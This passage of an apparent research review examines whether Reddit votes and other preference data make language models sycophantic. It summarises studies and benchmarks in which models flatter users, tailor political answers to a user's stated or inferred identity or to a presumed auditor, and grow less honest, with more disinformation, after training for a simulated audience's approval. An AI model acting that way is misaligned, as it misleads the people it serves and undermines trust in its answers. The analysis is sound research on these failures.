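In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) used a larger set of 680 subreddits to try to work out what each community values. They defined 19 attributes. Nine concern how people communicate, such as politeness, humour and sarcasm. The other ten are basic human values, such as tradition, security and benevolence, from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. A large language model rewrote comments to show more or less of one attribute while keeping the meaning. Small models learned to recognise each attribute from these versions, and a preference model then learned how much weight to give each attribute in each context.

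Across 45 test subreddits, the model with the attributes picked the higher-scoring comment 84.9 per cent of the time, compared with 83.7 per cent for a similar model without them. In r/humor, accuracy rose from 87.3 to 91.8 per cent with the communication attributes alone. In r/Conservative, it rose from 74.5 to 75.4 per cent whether the model used the communication attributes, the values or both.

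In r/Conservative, the ten values did not help the model more than politeness and sarcasm did, as we might expect them to if voters there cared mainly about conservative values. This is weak evidence against a preference for agreement, because none of the 19 attributes records which side a comment takes. The model without these attributes is also given the full text, so its 74.5 per cent may already depend on stance.

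Without training on votes, GPT-4o predicted them correctly only 57.9 per cent of the time on average, although it can usually recognise a clear and informed answer. Votes must therefore depend on much besides general quality, including timing. A standard reward model's accuracy rose from 80.9 to 83.7 per cent when it also received information about when people posted, a larger gain than the 19 attributes produced.

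Li and colleagues trained their models on comments from 2022. On comments from January 2023, their own model's accuracy fell from 84.9 to 69.3 per cent, and the standard reward model's fell to 56.2 per cent, not far above guessing. Communities may have moved on to topics and jokes that were not in the training data. The first test may also have been too easy, if the training data included other comments from the same threads. In either case, much of what the models learned was not a lasting standard for what makes a good comment.

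### Training for the approval of a simulated audience

Reddit's archives contain votes only on comments already posted. A developer who wants an audience's reaction to new text can use language models to simulate the audience. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, collected simulated reactions to texts by two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. These models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people with different personalities, who each chose between two versions of a text.

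The researchers then trained each model on the version that most of the audience preferred, so the majority decided, as with a Reddit score. In a second method, the model also learned to predict what each audience member thought of the two versions. The table shows how often GPT-4o flagged problems before training and after training with the second method.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
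|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist language in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in social media posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Most problems became somewhat more common, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. One post written after training gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78, and one sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, which the product description did not mention. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation on social media, is for Qwen alone. Llama's disinformation fell by 28.9 per cent, even though the audience also came to prefer its posts. The abstract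 also pairs Llama's 4.9 per cent gain in votes with a 22.3 per cent rise in campaign disinformation that came from Qwen under the other training method.

The experiment shows that training a model for an audience's approval can make it less honest even when nobody asks it to be dishonest. It does not show that the model learns to agree with its audience, because the 20 simulated people had no shared opinion and El and Zou did not measure whether the texts moved towards anybody's views. They checked the results with real people only for Llama's sales pitches, where participants chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent).

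A small change would make this a test of whether models learn to agree with their audience. The researchers could give 80 per cent of the simulated people one view on gun control, train a model on their choices, and then do the same with the opposite majority. If the two models then took different sides when writing for a new, evenly divided audience, they would have learned the majority opinion of their training audience and not just a more persuasive style. Simulated voters may exaggerate the effect, since a language model told to play a conservative might reward conservative statements more reliably than a real conservative would.

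### Who trains on Reddit votes now

Most documented uses of this data are in research. Movva and colleagues also include Stanford's Reddit data among seven widely used preference datasets. They note that developers often mix several datasets, which can dilute the influence of any one audience's preferences. For instance, Reddit voters reward flippant jokes, while the annotators behind Anthropic's public dataset penalise them. A model trained on both gets conflicting training signals about jokes, and might also get conflicting signals about criticising the user.

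There is less evidence on commercial assistants, and it is older. Stanford wrote in March 2023 that Anthropic had attested to collecting preferences from Reddit by a different method, without releasing the data. This confirms that a leading developer has used Reddit as a source of preference data, but not that any assistant on sale in 2026 learned from votes. Reddit's licensing deals don't establish that either, because a company can train a model to predict the text of Reddit comments without using their scores to decide which responses are better.

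Researchers without a licence depend on old votes. ComPRed uses an archive collected in April 2023, and PrefPalette uses one from January 2023. Both teams describe theirs as the last licensed public collection. PrefPalette was much less accurate on comments only slightly newer than its training data, so a model built from these archives today may have learned what Reddit liked several years ago, including opinions its communities no longer hold.

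## Do assistants tell people what they already believe, and does preference data cause it?

Researchers can test whether assistants tell people what they already believe without knowing whether those assistants learned from Reddit votes. Three audits published in 2026 did this with political questions. In all three, the answers moved towards the views the user appeared to hold. How far they moved depended on the model and on how the user's politics came across. The cause has been harder to find. The usual explanation is that people who label preference pairs reward agreement, but two studies from the autumn of 2026 cast doubt on it.

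### Who the user is and what the user thinks

In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models short news items about American policy and asked for an opinion in at most 200 words. Each of the 450 items contained some facts that favoured the left and some that favoured the right. Some prompts also described the user as a member of one of nine political groups from a Pew Research Center typology, from the Progressive Left to Faith and Flag Conservatives. Others included a first-person argument for one side that revealed nothing else about the user. The rest had both additions or neither. Three language models then rated each response from −10 (far left) to 10 (far right).

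The description alone moved all 13 models towards the group's politics. An argument without a description also moved most of them, but less. The table shows how much further right a model's answers were with a right-wing addition than with a left-wing one.

| Model | Description of the user's group | User's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

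Models that reacted strongly to the group generally reacted weakly to the argument (rank correlation −0.76). Kimi K2.5 moved away from the user's argument, so it would have appeared resistant to sycophancy in a test that used only stated opinions.

To react to the group, a model has to predict the user's opinion from the opinions of similar people. Sometimes the prediction outweighed what the user had written. When a user from the Committed Conservatives group argued for a left-wing position, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B moved right by 6.9 and 6.8 points, away from the user's stated view and towards the group's usual one. An assistant that had learned to please a community would behave this way. The models that Kumar and colleagues trained similarly wrote for whichever subreddit the prompt named. Fu and colleagues did not study what caused the behaviour.

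The additions also affected which facts the models mentioned. The judges flagged 9 per cent of responses for leaving out one side's facts when the prompt contained only the news item. The share rose to 20 per cent when the prompt added a description of the group and 28 per cent when it added an argument. The sizes of the political shifts are less certain, particularly for prompts with both additions, where the judges agreed less with each other. On 100 of those responses, the judges' average rating correlated at 0.63 with human ratings.

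### Guessing who is running the test

Political-bias tests usually give a model a questionnaire without saying who is asking, and most find that the leading models lean left. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) argue that this is partly because the models adapt their answers to the person they infer is running the test.

Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered the 500 Pew survey questions that divided Democrats and Republicans most. The prompts differed only in their opening line, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Researchers then checked which party's supporters each answer resembled more.

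| Opening line | Questions on which the answer was closer to Democrats' |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Across the six models, the conservative line lowered the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, and the effect appeared again when the researchers repeated the experiment. The progressive line made less difference, partly because the models' answers were already close to Democrats' without it. When the asker claimed to be a university researcher who audits AI, the share stayed within 5 points of its level with no opening line.

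For 30 of the questions, Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. The models picked the Democratic answer 75 per cent of the time with no opening line, 87 per cent for a progressive asker and 19 per cent for a conservative one. When asked to describe the likely asker, the models mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic in 94 per cent of responses.

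These results show that the models adapt to a stated identity, but they are weaker evidence that the models lean left because they presume the asker is an academic. If that were the cause, most of the lean should disappear when the asker is someone else. The researchers tested this with an "ordinary American", a retiree and a student. On their scale, describing the asker as a conservative Republican moved the answers 0.47 to the right, compared with 0.035 for the ordinary American, 0.032 for the retiree and practically nothing for the student. Most of the lean therefore remained, which is evidence against this explanation unless the models still treated a multiple-choice question as part of a survey, whatever the opening line said.

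A model could also treat the opening line, "As a conservative Republican", as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some of the shift, but note that the models that started furthest left moved furthest right (correlation 0.80), which they take as a sign of adaptation to an audience. However, following an instruction would produce the same pattern if it brought every model to a similar conservative position, because models that started further left would have further to move.

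### Clues in the wording of a question

Few people state their party before asking a question, but their wording can reveal it. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with pairs of questions on ten disputed topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. Some pairs differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Others included a claim that favoured one side, for example that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy grow. A further test kept the question the same and added a short biography of the user.

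On a five-point scale, the contested terms shifted the models' stance by an average of 0.74 points and the built-in claims by 1.14. The second figure is harder to interpret, because a model can accept without contradiction that immigration strains services and that it helps growth. Stating that the user was liberal or conservative produced gaps ranging from 0.61 points (Claude Haiku 5.5) to 1.48 (Qwen 3.6 27B). The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference. This is consistent with the large identity effects Fu and colleagues found, since their groups were political and the descriptions mentioned which party the members supported.

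Models sometimes changed sides, which a shift of 0.74 points does not show by itself. In the seven models with downloadable weights, changing the terms reversed the side the model supported in 16.9 per cent of pairs. The three closed models reversed in 4.2 per cent of pairs, almost entirely because of GPT-6 Luna, which reversed in 20.9 per cent of multiple-choice pairs. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reversed in at most 0.9 per cent of multiple-choice pairs.

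Macmillan-Scott and colleagues could not tell which part of training was responsible. The models' published training methods differ in too many ways, and no method was associated with greater susceptibility. A model might learn from ordinary text that people who write "illegal immigrants" usually go on to argue for tighter borders, and continue in the same vein. Or it might learn from preference pairs that answers agreeing with the user are preferred.

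### How training amplifies a preference for agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out mathematically when the second explanation holds. They considered prompts where the user believes something false, so an answer either agrees with the mistake or corrects it.

If a developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, a reward model that only slightly prefers agreement can make agreeing with false beliefs the normal response, even though the assistant itself hasn't changed. Suppose an assistant agrees with a false belief 20 per cent of the time, and the reward model always scores agreement slightly higher than correction. With four answers, there is a 59 per cent chance that at least one agrees and so an agreeing answer is selected. With 16, the chance is 97 per cent.

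Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. If *s* is the share of answers that agree before training, the share afterwards is

$$s' = \frac{s\,m_1}{s\,m_1 + (1-s)\,m_0}$$

Here *m*₁ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the agreeing answers, and *m*₀ is the same average over the corrections. In both, *r* is the reward and β measures how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the original assistant. Agreement grows whenever *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀.

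If every agreeing answer gets a reward of 1 and every correction gets 0, agreement rises from 20 to 40 per cent with β = 1 and to 65 per cent with β = 2. An assistant that started at 1 per cent would reach only about 3 per cent with β = 1 and 7 per cent with β = 2. Training therefore raises agreement by the most percentage points when the assistant already gives both kinds of answer fairly often.

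The exponential gives extra weight to the highest rewards, so average rewards can be misleading. Suppose agreement gets a reward of 1, while nine corrections in ten get 0 and the tenth, which is excellent, gets 5. Corrections then average only 0.5. Under weak training (β = 0.1), agreement rises slightly from 20 per cent. Under strong training (β = 1), the excellent corrections outweigh the other answers, and agreement falls to about 4 per cent. Agreement grows under strong training only if agreeing answers are overrepresented among those with high rewards.

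As with the r/ChangeMyView pairs, a reward model can learn to favour agreement only from pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other does not.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using questions to which the user adds a wrong guess, such as that muscle turns into fat without exercise. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the guess and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with three public reward models. The agreeing answers got the higher average reward on 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. When the researchers then generated several answers from another model and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the rest.

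Tone may partly explain the 30 to 40 per cent figure. The researchers produced the two sets of answers by instructing a model either to support the user or to put accuracy first, and the supportive answers may have been warmer or more confident. They acknowledge this problem but did not control for length or sentiment.

### What people prefer when the user is wrong

Preference data has been a suspected cause of sycophancy since 2023, when Sharma, Tong and colleagues published *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They found sycophancy in five assistants, and that people and reward models often preferred a well-written sycophantic answer. After they controlled for truthfulness, answers that matched the user's beliefs were still more likely to be preferred. In 2025 OpenAI published an account of sycophancy in GPT-4o. According to Shapira and colleagues' summary, training had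 given too much weight to short-term preference signals.

People may have good reason to prefer an answer that agrees with them, because they are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. A language model judged whether each claim by a user was valid and rated responses from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). Its judgements matched those of human labellers on about 92 per cent of test examples.

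They applied this method to three preference datasets. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset, the preferred response was more agreeable than the other one in 35.5 per cent of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The table compares this gap with those in Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models.

| Dataset | Who chose | All pairs | User right about a fact | User wrong about a moral or personal matter |
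|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the site | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In many pairs, the two responses were equally agreeable, especially in Community Alignment, where this was true of 70 per cent of pairs. In the remaining pairs, people slightly favoured the more agreeable response, choosing it 59 per cent of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52 per cent in Community Alignment.

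In HH-RLHF, the preference was weaker when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter than when the user was right about a fact, so much of it may be reasonable. Chatbot Arena fits the older explanation better, because the gap was largest when the user was wrong. That figure could be imprecise, since the researchers report any category with more than 100 examples, and with only about 100, chance could change the gap by about 13 points in either direction.

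A reward model can learn to favor agreement even from reasonable preferences. If users are usually right, it can predict most of the preferred responses from agreement alone and never learn to check the user's claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest balancing the data to include enough cases where the user needs correcting.

They also found a larger effect that needs no further training. Placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. Including an earlier conversation with a different person also raised it. A long analytical text with no personal content slightly reduced it. An assistant that remembers its users could therefore become more agreeable even if its reward model and preference data stay the same.

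### Sycophancy before preference training

Another way to find the cause is to measure sycophancy after each stage of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) does this for SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three small model families whose developers have released the intermediate versions. Each model first learned to predict text, then to imitate good responses, and then to favour the preferred response in each pair.

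The researchers ran three tests. The first measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected. The second measured how often it sided with an opinion the user had stated, where 50 per cent would be neutral. The third measured how often, when giving personal advice, it validated the user's feelings, avoided direct guidance or accepted the user's account without question. Each cell in the table shows the percentage after imitation, followed by the percentage after preference training.

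| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Flatters in personal advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In each case, the model's score before preference training was already at least 92 per cent of its score afterwards. Even models that had only learned to predict text sided with the user's opinion about 72 per cent of the time. Flattery in personal advice rose most during imitation training, from 41–53 per cent to 75–84 per cent. The starting figures for advice are rough because the researchers had to exclude many incoherent responses from the early models.

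The amplification result is compatible with these numbers. After imitation training, SmolLM3 already sided with the user 92 per cent of the time, so preference training had little room to increase agreement. Shapira and colleagues also found that reward models favoured corrections on most prompts. Training on such rewards should reduce sycophancy, as it did in four of the nine comparisons.

However, the study doesn't rule out human preferences as a cause of flattery. Much of the material the models imitated came from larger assistants that had already been through preference training. If those assistants learned to flatter from human labels, the smaller models could have copied them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot trace this influence. It is also unclear how much human judgement went into the preference pairs. One of the four sources of pairs for OLMo 3 is named "llm_judged",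 which suggests that a language model chose the winners.

Preference training also changed how OLMo 3 flattered people much more than the overall score suggests. On posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a subreddit where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, the training made the model more likely to validate the poster (from 74.0 to 87.6 per cent) and to avoid direct guidance (from 65.8 to 83.9 per cent). But the model accepted the poster's account of the situation less often (from 87.7 to 70.5 per cent).

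Later training can also increase agreement. OLMo 3's last training stage used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, without preference pairs, yet it raised agreement with users' opinions from 81.8 to 93.5 per cent.

### From askers to onlookers

None of these studies trained a model on Reddit votes. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset is not one of the three that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, and Yang and colleagues don't list it in the training data for their three model families. OLMo 3 learned from study flashcards made from Reddit text, but those contain no votes. Shapira and colleagues name their reward models but don't list the training data, which could include some Reddit votes.

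Yang and colleagues checked the Stanford dataset separately. They recorded a model's internal activity when it chose the option that agreed with a user and when it chose the other, and took the average difference as a "sycophancy direction". They then measured how strongly each comment in 1,000 pairs of Reddit comments activated this direction. The comment with more votes scored higher in 52 to 53 per cent of pairs, depending on the model. The average difference in score between winner and loser was a quarter to a half of that in the models' own preference data.

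This suggests that Reddit votes reward flattery less than ordinary preference labels do, but the measure is doubtful. The texts that activated the direction most in OLMo 3 were school maths problems about invented characters. Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring texts often contain names like "Michael" and cheerful words like "glad", so the direction may partly track a pleasant tone. The measure also concerns agreement with the person asking, not with the voters. Voters could strongly prefer comments that match their own opinions and still produce a result near 50 per cent, because they sometimes share the asker's view and sometimes reject it.

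In the simple model from earlier, suppose the asker believes something false, *p* is the share of judges who hold the same belief, and *a* is again 0.10. A correction then needs a quality lead of 2*a*(2*p* − 1).

| Who judges | Share who hold the asker's belief | Quality lead that a correction needs |
|---|---|---|
| The asker alone | 100% | 0.20 |
| A sympathetic subreddit | 70% | 0.08 |
| A divided subreddit | 50% | 0 |
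| A hostile subreddit | 30% | −0.08 |

In the hostile subreddit, the correction can win even if it is somewhat worse than the answer that agrees with the asker. Askers who label their own answers always push the reward model towards agreeing with them, while onlookers push it towards whatever most onlookers believe. If hostile and sympathetic subreddits were equally common in the training data, the preference for agreeing with the asker would cancel out, but the preference for agreeing with Reddit would remain.

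Shapira and colleagues make a related conjecture, that models trained on labels from the people who wrote the prompts will be more sycophantic than models trained on labels from other people. They did not test it. Chatbot Arena's large gap fits the conjecture, since its visitors judge answers to their own questions, but the datasets also differ in topics, models and the instructions people received. If the short-term signals in GPT-4o's training came from users rating their own chats, for example with a thumbs-up, that episode also involved askers' ratings and provides little evidence about the effect of onlookers' votes.

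Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief, just large enough to stop training from making such agreement more common. This would miss the kind of agreement that onlookers reward. If an answer repeats a false belief that is popular on Reddit but that the user doesn't hold, it contradicts the user and incurs no penalty. To catch these answers, developers would need a separate check, such as the test with opposing subreddit names suggested earlier.

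### r/AmITheAsshole verdicts as a yardstick

Some tests of sycophancy use Reddit votes to determine the correct answer. In r/AmITheAsshole, commenters judge the person who posted, and the subreddit officially adopts the verdict of the highest-scoring comment. ELEPHANT, the benchmark that Yang and colleagues used for personal advice, includes 2,000 posts with the verdict "You're the Asshole". If a model tells one of these posters that they did nothing wrong, the answer is scored as sycophantic.

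The benchmark also contains human responses to the same posts, which Yang and colleagues compared with those of the finished models.

| Response to a poster the subreddit judged to be in the wrong | Humans | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the poster's feelings | 6.7% | 52.1% | 82.4% | 52.6% |
| Avoids direct guidance | 4.2% | 69.6% | 87.0% | 83.2% |
| Accepts the poster's account | 64.6% | 92.3% | 74.3% | 91.6% |

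The comparison exaggerates the difference between humans and models, because the benchmark uses posts where the crowd had sided against the poster. But on a broader set of advice questions, humans still validated the asker only 19 per cent of the time, compared with 61 to 89 per cent for the models. Onlookers don't have to keep the asker happy, and in these cases their bluntness is useful.

The verdicts are still votes, so they have the same problems as votes elsewhere on Reddit. If most members of the subreddit think that adults owe their parents nothing, a poster who criticises a sibling for neglecting their mother may lose the vote. An assistant that takes the poster's side would then count as sycophantic, even if most people outside the subreddit would agree with the assistant.

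ELEPHANT includes a second test that depends less on the crowd being right. It uses 1,591 posts in which the subreddit judged the poster not in the wrong, each retold from the other person's point of view. A model that clears both people seems to be siding with whoever is telling the story. This is better evidence of sycophancy, although in some quarrels both people are reasonable, and the test only lets the model answer that the poster is or is not in the wrong.

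A model trained on r/AmITheAsshole votes would probably score as less sycophantic on the 2,000 posts, because the same voters would supply both the training labels and the correct answers. The lower score could mean that the model had become more honest with people, or only that it had learned the subreddit's opinions. To find out which, the developer could ask a panel from outside Reddit to judge the same posts, then check the model's answers where the panel and the subreddit disagree.
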